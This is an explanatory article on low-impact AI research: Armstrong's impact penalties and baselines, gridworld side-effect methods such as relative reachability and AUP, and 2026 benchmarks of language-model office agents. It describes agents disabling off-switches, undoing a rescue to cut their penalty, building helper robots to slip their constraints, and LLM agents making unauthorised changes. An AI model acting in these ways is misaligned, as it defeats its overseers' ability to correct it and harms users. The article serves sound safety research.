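# High impact from low-impact AI: carrying safe behaviour from a counterfactual world into the actual one

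## Low-impact AI and the problem of getting useful work from it

A low-impact AI, or reduced-impact AI, is a hypothetical AI that pursues a goal but is penalized for changing the world in important ways. The idea belongs to AI safety, the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed much of the early theory of low-impact AI between 2012 and 2015.

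Penalising an AI for having a large impact blocks beneficial impacts as well as harmful ones. Armstrong's post *High impact from low impact* (2015) illustrates this with an asteroid on course for the Earth. A laser could destroy the asteroid, but its operators need an AI to supply the coordinates for aiming it. The AI's goals are to give correct coordinates and to have little impact. Saving the planet would be an enormous impact, so the AI withholds the coordinates and the asteroid hits.

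### Why anyone would want low impact

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015; cited by later authors as 2017, the year of its release) is the fullest statement of the approach. It starts from three ordinary goals: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak AI would pursue these roughly as people intend, but a very powerful one could make more paperclips by seizing the Earth's resources and then colonising other planets. It could also end spam by shutting down the internet, and destroy a patient's cancer cells by destroying all of the patient's cells.

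The usual way to make an AI's goal safer is to add clauses that forbid particular harms, such as killing people, imprisoning them, making them less happy or taking away their sense of being free. The list grows as the AI becomes more powerful, because new abilities can let it do harm that no existing clause covers. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, argues instead for an AI that has fewer side effects of any kind. Which effects count as "bad" depends on everything people care about, so a list of bad effects has no simple core that a machine could learn, whereas "have fewer side effects" might have one. An AI that disturbs little in general would also leave alone whatever its designers forgot to mention.

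Victoria Krakovna, who has designed impact measures, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and neutral about human values. An example from Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, supports her. If an AI running a chemical plant is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, it may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. Low impact is therefore a rough proxy for low harm. It could still be useful against the disasters that worried Armstrong and Levinstein, since an AI that takes control of the planet would disturb almost anything that could be measured.

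### Early versions

Armstrong's first attempt at a formula, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), began with the observation that the goal of an unrestrained superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people, would be the most important fact about the future. If that goal were to fill the universe with smiley faces, the name of the next US president would hardly matter. Armstrong reasoned that knowing about a low-impact AI, by contrast, should tell you little about the future, and a world without it should look much like the world with it.

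To make the comparison precise, he imagined a "master" AI whose only action is to write the source code of a second AI, the "disciple". The code travels down a wire, and a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The master compares the future in which the code arrives with the one in which it does not.

A second post, *Reduced impact AI* (2013), proposed testing whether the AI's activity could be detected instead of measuring the difference between futures. In this test, a hypothetical, much smarter version of the AI searches all the data in a slice of the future fifty years from now for signs that the AI ever ran. The AI should choose actions that leave this examiner unable to tell. Armstrong described the scheme, before he added any goal to it, as a complicated way of making the AI do nothing.

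The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the broader strategy "domesticity" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, Bostrom thought it extremely hard to specify how a superintelligence should behave in the world at large, but perhaps feasible to specify how it should behave in one particular situation. Designers could therefore motivate it to "confine itself to acting on a small scale, within a narrow context". Danaher worried that the AI's idea of a small scale would have to match ours, which a formula for impact would have to ensure.

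### The penalty and the baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's overall utility, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, as

*U* = *u* − *μR*

Here *u* is the score for the goal, such as paperclips made or spam filtered. *R* is the impact penalty, which grows with the AI's effect on the world. The weight *μ* sets how much impact matters relative to the goal.

The score *u* needs an upper bound, and the AI should be able to get close to it easily. Suppose *u* counted paperclips without limit. However large the penalty for conquering the Earth, some number of paperclips would outweigh it, and an AI able to make that many would accept the penalty. Armstrong's 2012 example was a paperclip maker whose score rises up to a thousand clips and then stays flat.

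Bounding a goal does not by itself make it safe. A participant in *Superintelligence 14* (2014), an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, recalled Bostrom's warning that even the goal of making exactly ten paperclips could lead an AI to cover the universe with computing infrastructure. One way this could happen is that the AI can always spend more resources on checking its count. The bound limits what the AI can gain from drastic action, and the penalty *R* is supposed to exceed that gain.

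The penalty also needs a *baseline* to compare the actual world with. Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which the AI never turns on. They make that world physically possible with a small device that sends the switch-on signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal and leaving the AI off. The AI can then estimate two probability distributions over futures, one for the case where it turns on and one for the case where it stays off.

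The designers can make the chance of a blocked signal as small as they like, so the AI will almost certainly run. The comparison still makes sense because a conditional probability (the probability of one thing given another) does not depend on how likely the condition is.

People would notice whether the AI had started and would act differently as a result. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore put it in a sealed box that hides its activity from people, so that its mere existence does not count as an impact. They rely on the penalty, rather than the box, to restrain the AI. Later researchers mostly compare the AI's actions with its own inaction instead. Lindner and colleagues note that this standard is slightly different, because an idle AI can still influence its surroundings by being there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, still use the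 world without the AI as a baseline. They count performance as detrimental if people get less value than they would if nobody deployed the agent. They judge outcomes by human preferences, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein measure how much the world changes, whether for better or worse.

### Measuring the difference between two worlds

Directly comparing the probability distributions over worlds with and without the running AI fails as a measure of impact. At the level of atoms, everything the AI does changes everything that comes later. A simpler problem is that each fully specified world either contains the running AI or does not, so its probability is zero in one of the two distributions. The distributions are therefore entirely different whatever the AI plans.

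*Coarse-graining* deals with this by sorting worlds into classes and ignoring differences within a class. The designers pick a large number of variables, and two worlds belong to the same class if all their readings agree. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, along with millions or billions more. The variables are deliberately unrelated, so that an AI that tried to gain great power would find it hard to leave all of them undisturbed.

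Just 300 yes-or-no readings give about 10⁹⁰ classes. The designers must leave out variables that directly reveal whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity use, but they can include the whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to detect against normal variation. The readings only define the classes, and the AI estimates the probabilities, so nobody has to take the readings.

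Write *V* for one complete set of readings. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's formulas for the penalty is then

*R* = max |P(*V* | on) − P(*V* | off)|

The penalty is the largest gap, across all classes, between a class's probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off.

A small example has three classes of world and two plans.

| | AI off | Modest plan | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
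| Probability of class 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Probability of class 2 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Probability of class 3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Largest gap, *R* | 0 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Goal score, *u* | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| *U* with *μ* = 10 | 0 | 0.2 | −6.8 |

The modest plan achieves less of the goal and barely moves the probabilities, so it scores 0.4 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The takeover achieves the whole goal and puts nearly all the probability in class 3, so it scores 1 − 10 × 0.78 = −6.8. Doing nothing scores 0. The AI therefore picks the modest plan, as its designers hoped.

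The formula also treats chaos sensibly, because it does not penalise the AI for effects that nobody could foresee. Suppose that the AI cooks breakfast for an undecided voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits, feels differently about the day and tips a close election. The effect is large, but the AI's forecast for the election is the same with or without the breakfast. For this reason, Armstrong's 2012 post has the AI estimate each probability first and only then take the difference. If the AI estimated the difference directly, it would know that its actions will shift some hurricane somewhere, and it would be penalised for that hurricane without knowing where it will strike.

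Armstrong and Levinstein say that *R* should have no upper limit, but this formula takes only the largest gap between two probabilities, which can never exceed 1, so the penalty never exceeds *μ*. With many classes it can be far smaller. If a takeover left the readings spread evenly over a million classes, the largest gap might be only about one in a million. Adding up the gaps over all classes, as one of the measures in the 2012 post does, avoids this problem, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of their formula. They also concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every reading to whatever value it liked. They hope the penalty would deter it earlier, because it could not gain that much control without disturbing some of the readings.

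### Why the weight may have no safe setting

The obvious way to get useful work from such an AI is to start with a very large *μ*, at which it does nothing, and lower *μ* until it does something helpful. This works well in the example above. The modest plan beats doing nothing when *μ* is below 20 and beats the takeover when *μ* is above about 0.79, so any value in between is safe.

That range depends on the modest plan having an *R* of only 0.02. If people notice what the AI has done and react to it, the same plan might have an *R* of 0.30, and the safe range would shrink to between 1.25 and 1.33. Designers who lowered *μ* from 10 in steps of 0.5 would then go from an idle AI at 1.5 to a takeover at 1.0 without warning. If the plan's *R* rises to 0.32, no safe value of *μ* remains, because either doing nothing or taking over always scores higher than the modest plan.

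Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers might lower the penalty weight *μ* a million times without the AI doing anything, then skip the safe range on the next step and land in the dangerous one. Armstrong already suspected this in 2013, when he wrote that most weights would produce an AI that either ignores the penalty or does nothing, and that he could not say what happens in between. Lindner and colleagues find the same problem in how practitioners tune such weights, since a search with any fixed step size may jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Smaller steps would not always help, because in their chemical plant example the only choice is between a plant that stands idle and one that may release poison.

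The case with no safe range is more serious, and Armstrong and Levinstein suspect it is common. Once people know that an AI has done something, they will report and argue about it, and the news may change economic policy or later AI development. A capable AI can foresee much of this, so it counts towards *R*. The asteroid is the extreme case. If the AI stays off, the Earth is almost certainly ruined, and if it gives the right coordinates, the Earth almost certainly survives. *R* is then close to 1, its maximum, and a takeover that also stopped the asteroid would raise it hardly any further. This means that a *μ* low enough to permit the rescue gives no protection against the takeover.

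Experiments with current systems show a milder version of this trade-off. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested AI agents built on large language models that could do one another favours, some of which damaged the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm in the cases set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours that the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. This penalty targeted a harm that the experimenters had identified in advance. A penalty on every kind of change would not be targeted in this way, and it might well reduce useful help further.

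Armstrong and Levinstein proposed keeping the penalty strong and making a specific allowance for the wanted effect. They suggested this because people cannot list every harm they want to avoid, but can often say quite precisely what good they want done, such as pointing a laser in the right direction.

### The baseline and the assumed condition

Armstrong's proposal in *High impact from low impact* makes that allowance by changing the assumptions about the world built into the AI's goal. This adds a second counterfactual, which is easy to confuse with the baseline.

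In a simplified case, the AI's score *u* rewards correct coordinates, and its goal counts only worlds in which the laser is broken. The laser being broken is the *assumed condition*, or C. The laser actually works, so not-C holds.

| | AI off | AI gives correct coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| C: the laser is broken | Asteroid hits | Asteroid hits |
| Not-C: the laser works | Asteroid hits | Earth survives |

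The baseline is the left-hand column, and the penalty measures how far the right-hand column departs from it. The assumed condition selects the row in which the AI makes that comparison. Written out, the penalty becomes

*R* = max |P(*V* | on, C) − P(*V* | off, C)|

In the top row, the asteroid hits whatever the AI does, so the AI incurs almost no impact penalty for giving the correct coordinates, and it gives them. In reality the laser works, so it fires and the Earth survives. Armstrong's own design reaches the same result with two AIs that supply one coordinate each, both acting as if the other's message will arrive scrambled.

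This works without deceiving the AI, which may be almost certain that the laser works. Its goal assigns the same utility to every outcome in the not-C worlds, so nothing it could do there affects its choice. Armstrong calls this *indifference*.

Indifference also creates the danger, because the penalty restrains the AI in the world where C holds, and in the actual world C fails. If the AI can only send a pair of numbers, this may not matter much. With more freedom, it has other ways to satisfy its goal. In a follow-up eleven days later, *High impact from low impact, continued* (2015), Armstrong pointed out that the AI could build a robot that outputs the right coordinates if C holds and does something else if C fails. That robot is harmless under C, so the AI has no reason, given its goal, to build a safer one.

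Armstrong calls the behaviour he wants from the robot *nice*, meaning safe in a sense that nobody can fully define. The designers have reason to expect nice behaviour under C, because the penalty applies there, but they cannot define it. If they could, they would write it into the goal and would not need the assumed condition. Can they make an AI that is nice under C also nice under not-C, without first defining "nice"?

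## Choosing the counterfactual baseline, and the harm done by matching it

Armstrong's AI behaves well under C because of its impact penalty, which works only if it compares the world with a sensible baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which the AI never turns on. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers built small agents with impact penalties and found that this kind of baseline can lead an agent to destroy an object it has just earned a reward for saving. The alternatives they tried avoid this fault but have others.

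These agents used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Most tests took place in gridworlds, simulated grids where the agent moves one square at a time.

### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into a baseline and a measure of how far the actual world has moved away from it. After each step the agent receives

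*r* − *β* · *d*(*s*, *s′*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state of the world, *s′* is the baseline state, and *d* is the distance between *s* and *s′*. The weight *β* corresponds to *μ* in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula.

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if the agent is the only thing that changes the world. If people or natural processes change it too, the agent is penalised for their changes as well as its own, and it can lower its penalty by preventing them, which is called *interference*. In the researchers' example, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer. If the customer eats the dish, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt on its way to an unrelated goal to avoid the penalty.

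The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. It closely resembles the switched-off baseline. The customer eats the sushi in this baseline too, so the agent has no reason to step in. This baseline causes a problem when the agent's task is to change something. The change keeps the world different from the baseline, so the agent can lower its penalty by *offsetting*, which means undoing the change after it has collected the reward.

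*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent's earlier actions count as part of the normal world. A revised version of the 2018 paper compared all three baselines.

| Baseline | Comparison world | Sushi on its way to a customer | Vase on its way to destruction |
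|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Agent takes it away | Agent saves it and leaves it alone |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Agent leaves it alone | Agent saves it, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Agent leaves it alone | Agent saves it and leaves it alone |

### A vase saved and then broken

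In the vase case, a conveyor belt carries a vase to its end, where the vase will fall and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose that the vase would break at step 4 if the agent did nothing, and that the agent pays 2 points for every step at which the vase is whole in the actual world but broken in the baseline. (The penalty and the timing are invented for illustration.)

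| Plan | Reward | Steps that differ from the baseline | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save the vase and keep it safe | 50 | 17 | 34 | 16 |
| Save the vase, then put it back so that it breaks at step 8 | 50 | 4 | 8 | 42 |

The agent's best plan is to save the vase, take the reward and then let the vase break. The breakage benefits nobody, and the agent causes it only because the vase would have broken in the counterfactual world.

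No positive penalty weight makes the agent save the vase and keep it safe. If the penalty is *p* points per step, keeping the vase scores 50 − 17*p* and putting it back scores 50 − 4*p*, which is higher for every positive *p*. Once *p* exceeds 12.5, the agent does nothing. By the same reasoning, an AI that had earned its reward for deflecting an asteroid would have an incentive to ruin the Earth afterwards.

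The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalises each change only once. Suppose the agent loses 10 points for lifting the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing keeps the vase safe and brings no further penalty. Putting it back would be a new departure from inaction, so the agent would lose another 10. The agent ends with 40 points if it leaves the vase off the belt and 30 if it puts it back.

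The stepwise baseline has a weakness: it soon includes the effects of whatever the agent has already done. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase takes a few time steps to reach the ground, and by then it would break whether or not the agent did anything further. The usual repair is an *inaction rollout*. The agent simulates what would follow if it did nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and is penalised for the difference between these two futures. The penalty for breaking the vase then applies when the agent lets go of it.

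Even with rollouts, some side effects go unpenalised. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a second case. An agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. Once the door is open, inaction would lead to the vase breaking, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. With the inaction baseline, the vase is still whole in the comparison world, so the agent closes the door behind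 it.

Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action, but here people want it to. Saving the vase on the belt was the point of the task, while opening the door was only a means to reach the shop. The stepwise baseline discourages both kinds of offsetting, and the inaction baseline encourages both. Krakovna and colleagues suggested keeping the inaction baseline and using the task reward to specify which effects are wanted, by giving reward in every state where the task is complete. In the example above, the agent might get 2.5 points for each step at which the vase is whole, instead of 50 points at once. Putting the vase back would then lose the agent 2.5 points of reward per step while avoiding a penalty of only 2. This works only if the reward for the wanted effect exceeds the penalty for it and the designers can specify which effect they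 want.

### Relative reachability

A baseline also needs a measure of how far the actual state is from it. Earlier work on safe exploration measured only whether the agent could return to its starting state. With this measure, the agent receives the maximum penalty for its first irreversible action, so once it has broken one vase, breaking more adds no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed counting how many other states the agent puts out of reach. They define the reachability *R*(*s*; *x*) of a state *x* from the current state *s* as *γ* raised to the number of steps the agent needs to get there, where *γ* is a discount factor such as 0.99. If the agent can never get there, the reachability is zero. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, over all |*S*| possible states:

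*d*(*s*, *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

They trained agents for 10,000 episodes on each gridworld with 20 random seeds, and scored the results from 0 (unsafe behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour). In the sushi world, relative reachability scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. In the vase world, relative reachability with discounting scored 0 with the inaction baseline, because the agents put the vase back, and did well with the stepwise baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so in both cases a badly chosen penalty caused harm that was mostly absent without it.

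The penalty helped in a third test world, where the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Agents with no penalty, or with the older measure of reachability, scored 0. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1 with every baseline, since a box stuck in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

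The version with *γ* set to 1 avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline, because it counts a state as fully reachable however long the agent needs to get there. An agent that has saved a vase can still break it, so it has lost no options and has no penalty to reduce. But this version also ignores every change that the agent could reverse, however slowly.

The researchers tried eight values of *β* and kept whichever scored best on a hidden measure of what they really wanted, which designers would not have outside a simulation. The experiments therefore showed that a good value of *β* existed in each small world, but not how to find it without that measure. The method also had to compute the reachability of every state from every other, which is impractical in environments much larger than a gridworld.

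### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* or AUP, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things somebody might want it to do. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these totals compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

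Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

Suppose an idle agent could achieve 10 on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another, and an action changes these to 4 and 7. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7. Dividing this by 16 and multiplying by a *λ* of 0.67 gives about 0.29, which the agent subtracts from its task reward.

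Attainable utility preservation (AUP) was meant to leave people able to correct their mistakes. Designers will often give an agent a slightly wrong goal, notice, and replace it. This works only if the agent has not made the right goal unattainable and lets them intervene. AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses because of the second condition. An agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would let it disable its off-switch.

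The test used five gridworlds and 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The agents had to avoid pushing a box into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody.

| Agent | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
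| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, penalising losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The full version in the last row planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without such a model disabled the off-switch, because it judged each action's effect only one step ahead. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the box, which suggests that actions ruining one goal tend to ruin many others. The researchers had expected to need far more goals if the ability to achieve one were unrelated to the ability to achieve another.

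Gridworlds with a few dozen states are an easy setting. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder one, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life in which patterns of living cells grow, move and die. The paper concluded that AUP and similar measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. They let an agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each observation into one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. They counted changes to green cells that were unrelated to the task as side effects. On the level where new cells kept appearing at random, AUP earned 111% of the reward of the same learning algorithm without a penalty and caused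 39% of its side effects. AUP caused 27.8% of the side effects on a second level and 63% on a third, where it also earned less reward. On a fourth, it reduced side effects by only about a quarter. These figures come from levels on which the agents had also trained.

The same experiment included a penalty for any difference from the starting state. On levels where nothing moved by itself, agents with this penalty often protected the green cells better than AUP did, but earned less reward. On the level where new cells appeared, they wandered about and usually earned nothing. When Turner and colleagues raised AUP's penalty weight *λ* far enough, the AUP agent stopped moving.

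### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

The future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues starts from a reason for caring about side effects, namely that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it. The method rewards the agent for remaining able to complete a random later task, where each task is to reach some state of the world. If *F*(*i*) is the probability of task *i* and *N*ᵢ(*s*) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state *s*, the extra reward is proportional to

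Σᵢ *F*(*i*) · E[*γ*^*N*ᵢ(*s*)]

This encourages interference. Some possible later tasks involve the sushi, so the agent does better if it takes the dish before the customer can eat it. The paper defines an incentive to interfere as existing when some course of action would score higher than the baseline policy if the agent received only the extra reward. The baseline policy is usually to do nothing.

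To remove the incentive, the method imagines a second agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents then attempt the later task, and the real one gets credit only when both have finished:

Σᵢ *F*(*i*) · E[*γ*^max(*N*ᵢ(*s*), *N*ᵢ(*s′*))]

If the idle agent would need five steps, the real agent gains nothing by needing only two, but it loses if it needs eight. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the idle agent's world, the real agent earns no credit for saving it. The researchers proved that, under this rule, no course of action in a deterministic world can earn more of the extra reward than the baseline policy.

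In the sushi world, the exact method interfered once per episode without the baseline and never with it. A neural-network approximation interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. The approximation was less reliable at avoiding side effects. In the largest puzzle, where the exact method ran out of memory, the approximation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. The weight on the extra reward was the highest that still let the agent complete its task (or, for the approximation, earn at least 90% of the reward). Designers could apply that rule without a hidden measure of safety.

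The proof does not cover worlds with randomness. Suppose a person walks into the room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. We want the agent not to interfere in those 10% of cases, and not to break the vase itself in the other 90%. The agent therefore has to know which case it is in, and Krakovna and colleagues could not see how to arrange that outside a simulation. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty compares overall probabilities instead. If the vase were the only thing it measured, it would not penalise any plan that left the chance of a broken vase at 10%, even if the agent sometimes broke the vase itself.

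### Escaping the penalty by building a helper

Armstrong pointed out in 2015 that a low-impact AI might build a robot that is safe only under C. His *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) applied a similar idea to the newer measures.

In his gridworld, an agent earns its reward when any robot steps on a blue button, and earns less the longer this takes. The penalty measures how quickly the agent could get a robot onto a red button, compared with the baseline. This represents the agent's power over one feature of the world. The agent starts eight squares from the red button, with the parts of a second robot lying beside it.

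With the stepwise baseline, the agent can escape the penalty completely. It programs the helper to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the agent wants. Building the helper incurs no penalty, because the agent could still reach the red button as fast as before. Afterwards the agent does nothing forever, which is exactly what the baseline assumes, so its penalty is zero whatever the helper does. Rollouts that assume the agent does nothing may limit the helper a little, because it cannot tell the simulated future from the real one and has to keep to some restrictions in both.

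The inaction baseline works better, but an agent can still avoid the penalty by building a helper. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so an agent that used it would gain power over the red button and incur a penalty. The agent's penalty-free route takes 28 turns. A helper can take the short corridor in 9 turns without raising the penalty, because the agent is still eight squares away. If each turn of delay reduces the reward by 5%, the long route is worth about 0.24, while spending five turns building a helper and then sending it is worth about 0.49.

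To benefit, the agent has to give up control of the helper. If the agent could order the helper to step onto the red button, the helper's position would count towards the agent's power. The helper also has to avoid pressing the red button. Armstrong describes this as weakening a rule against having the power to do something into a rule against doing it.

Penalties on losing power still work in these examples, so the inaction baseline still stops an agent from giving up its options, which is what relative reachability measures. If the agent has to give the helper its own legs, it can no longer reach the red button, and it is penalised for that unless the helper still takes its orders. But the baseline no longer stops the agent from gaining power through others, including by a takeover.

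Using a helper is the clearest way to reduce the penalty, but the agent can also do so by restricting itself, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. For example, if it disables its own ability to turn while walking, it can go straight past the red button without ever being able to step on it.

### Doubts about impact measures in general

The obvious fix, counting the helper's abilities as the agent's own, requires designers to define what a helper is, and Armstrong doubts that they can. A robot programmed to walk in a straight line is hard to distinguish from a boulder rolling along the same path. Counting the abilities of everyone in the world would be worse, because it would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

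Some critics conclude that a workable measure would need an account of responsibility, including who is responsible for what a robot or a child does. Defenders reply that responsibility is irrelevant and that simple measures have already worked in complicated worlds. The SafeLife results partly support the claim about simple measures, but they do not address Armstrong's objection, because no agent in that game could build and program another.

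Another worry is that choosing a good baseline or deciding which effects to undo requires knowing what people value, and impact measures were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. The usual answer is that an impact measure doesn't have to be neutral about values. It is worth having if it is easier to specify than human values as a whole and keeps an AI with a flawed goal from doing permanent damage before people can correct it. The off-switch results are the best evidence for this, although they come from a very small world.

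A further problem is that an agent trained with an impact penalty may not end up with low impact as a goal. Armstrong could assume that his hypothetical AI pursues the utility function its designers wrote down, but in reinforcement learning the penalty is part of a training signal that strengthens some behaviours and weakens others. The agent can also do damage while it is still learning. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this and warned developers against relying blindly even on a well-tested penalty. They also expected competition to tempt developers to weaken a penalty that lowers performance.

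Krakovna and colleagues made a modest claim for their method. They described avoiding interference, offsetting and putting the box in the corner as a bare minimum for a safe and useful agent, and they conceded that penalising every difference from the baseline can also hinder changes people want.

### Side effects of language-model agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects in language-model agents, which can send emails and edit calendars on a user's behalf. It gave 11 models the same 201 office tasks, for a total of 2,211 runs. In 15.2% of the runs, the model changed or sent something the user had not authorised. About half of these cases were visible to people outside the organisation.

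Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. If a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email and two emails fit, the agent should ask which one. Every model had instructions to do this, but the models acted without asking in 38.8% of ambiguous tasks. They made unauthorised changes in 8.4% of the other tasks. Unauthorised changes were also about twice as common when the item was part of a series or had related records in another program as when it stood alone.

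Task success was a poor predictor of safety. DeepSeek V3.2 completed 87.6% of tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4. Across all models, 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Much of that figure comes from the ambiguous tasks, where the benchmark sets no goal and so counts every run as a success. On the unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

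This benchmark compares the agent's changes with a list of permitted changes instead of a counterfactual baseline. Its designers wrote down what the user had permitted for each task, and a program makes the comparison. The benchmark avoids the vase problem by separately checking whether the task is complete at the end, so an agent that moved a meeting as requested and then moved it back would fail. But someone has to write the permissions for every task, and impact measures were an attempt to avoid such lists. The benchmark also records whether a change was permitted and whether outsiders could see it, but not how much harm it did, so a stray comment on an internal ticket can count the same as a cancelled series of internal meetings.

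Some protections for these agents use reversibility instead. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. It also describes a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, which lets providers label a tool as destructive, though the labels are only advisory.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP and uses a counterfactual baseline. Several overseers, which may be smaller language models, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty adds up how far these scores differ from the overseers' scores for a cautious default action, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The weight on the penalty rises after every harmful step and falls slightly after every harmless one, so that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below a target the user chooses. With a target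 of 5%, one harmful step raises the weight by as much as 19 harmless steps lower it.

This offers a way to find a safe weight, provided that a high enough weight makes the agent safe and somebody can recognise harm when it happens. The guarantee covers the average over many steps, so a single disaster could still happen on the way to a safe weight.

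## Exempting one intended effect from the impact penalty

Krakovna and colleagues allowed for wanted effects by making the reward for them larger than the penalty. Armstrong left the reward unchanged and modified the penalty so that it no longer counts the wanted effect.

Exempting an intended effect relies on people being able to specify the benefit they want, even though they cannot list every harm they fear. Forgetting to exempt a benefit is less dangerous than forgetting to forbid a harm, which the AI may then cause, because the penalty still covers the benefit and the AI is merely less useful. The danger is that designers will write an exemption that allows more than they intended.

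### Exempting the message

In *Reduced impact AI*, a comet is heading for the Earth, and people have built a giant laser on the moon but lack the data to aim it. They ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. The AI's only goal is to save all humans, and nobody has seriously confined it. Armstrong wanted a penalty that would make this AI send the coordinates, do nothing else and switch itself off.

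Call the AI's message *O*. Armstrong and Levinstein write the modified penalty as

*R* = max |P(*V* | on, *O*) − P(*V* | off, *O*)|

Both probabilities now assume that somebody or something sent the message *O*. The original penalty compared a saved Earth with a ruined one and was close to 1. The new one compares two worlds in which the laser received the same coordinates. The laser destroys the comet in both, so the rescue adds nothing to *R*. If the AI also takes over the planet, that happens in only one of the two worlds, so the penalty applies in full.

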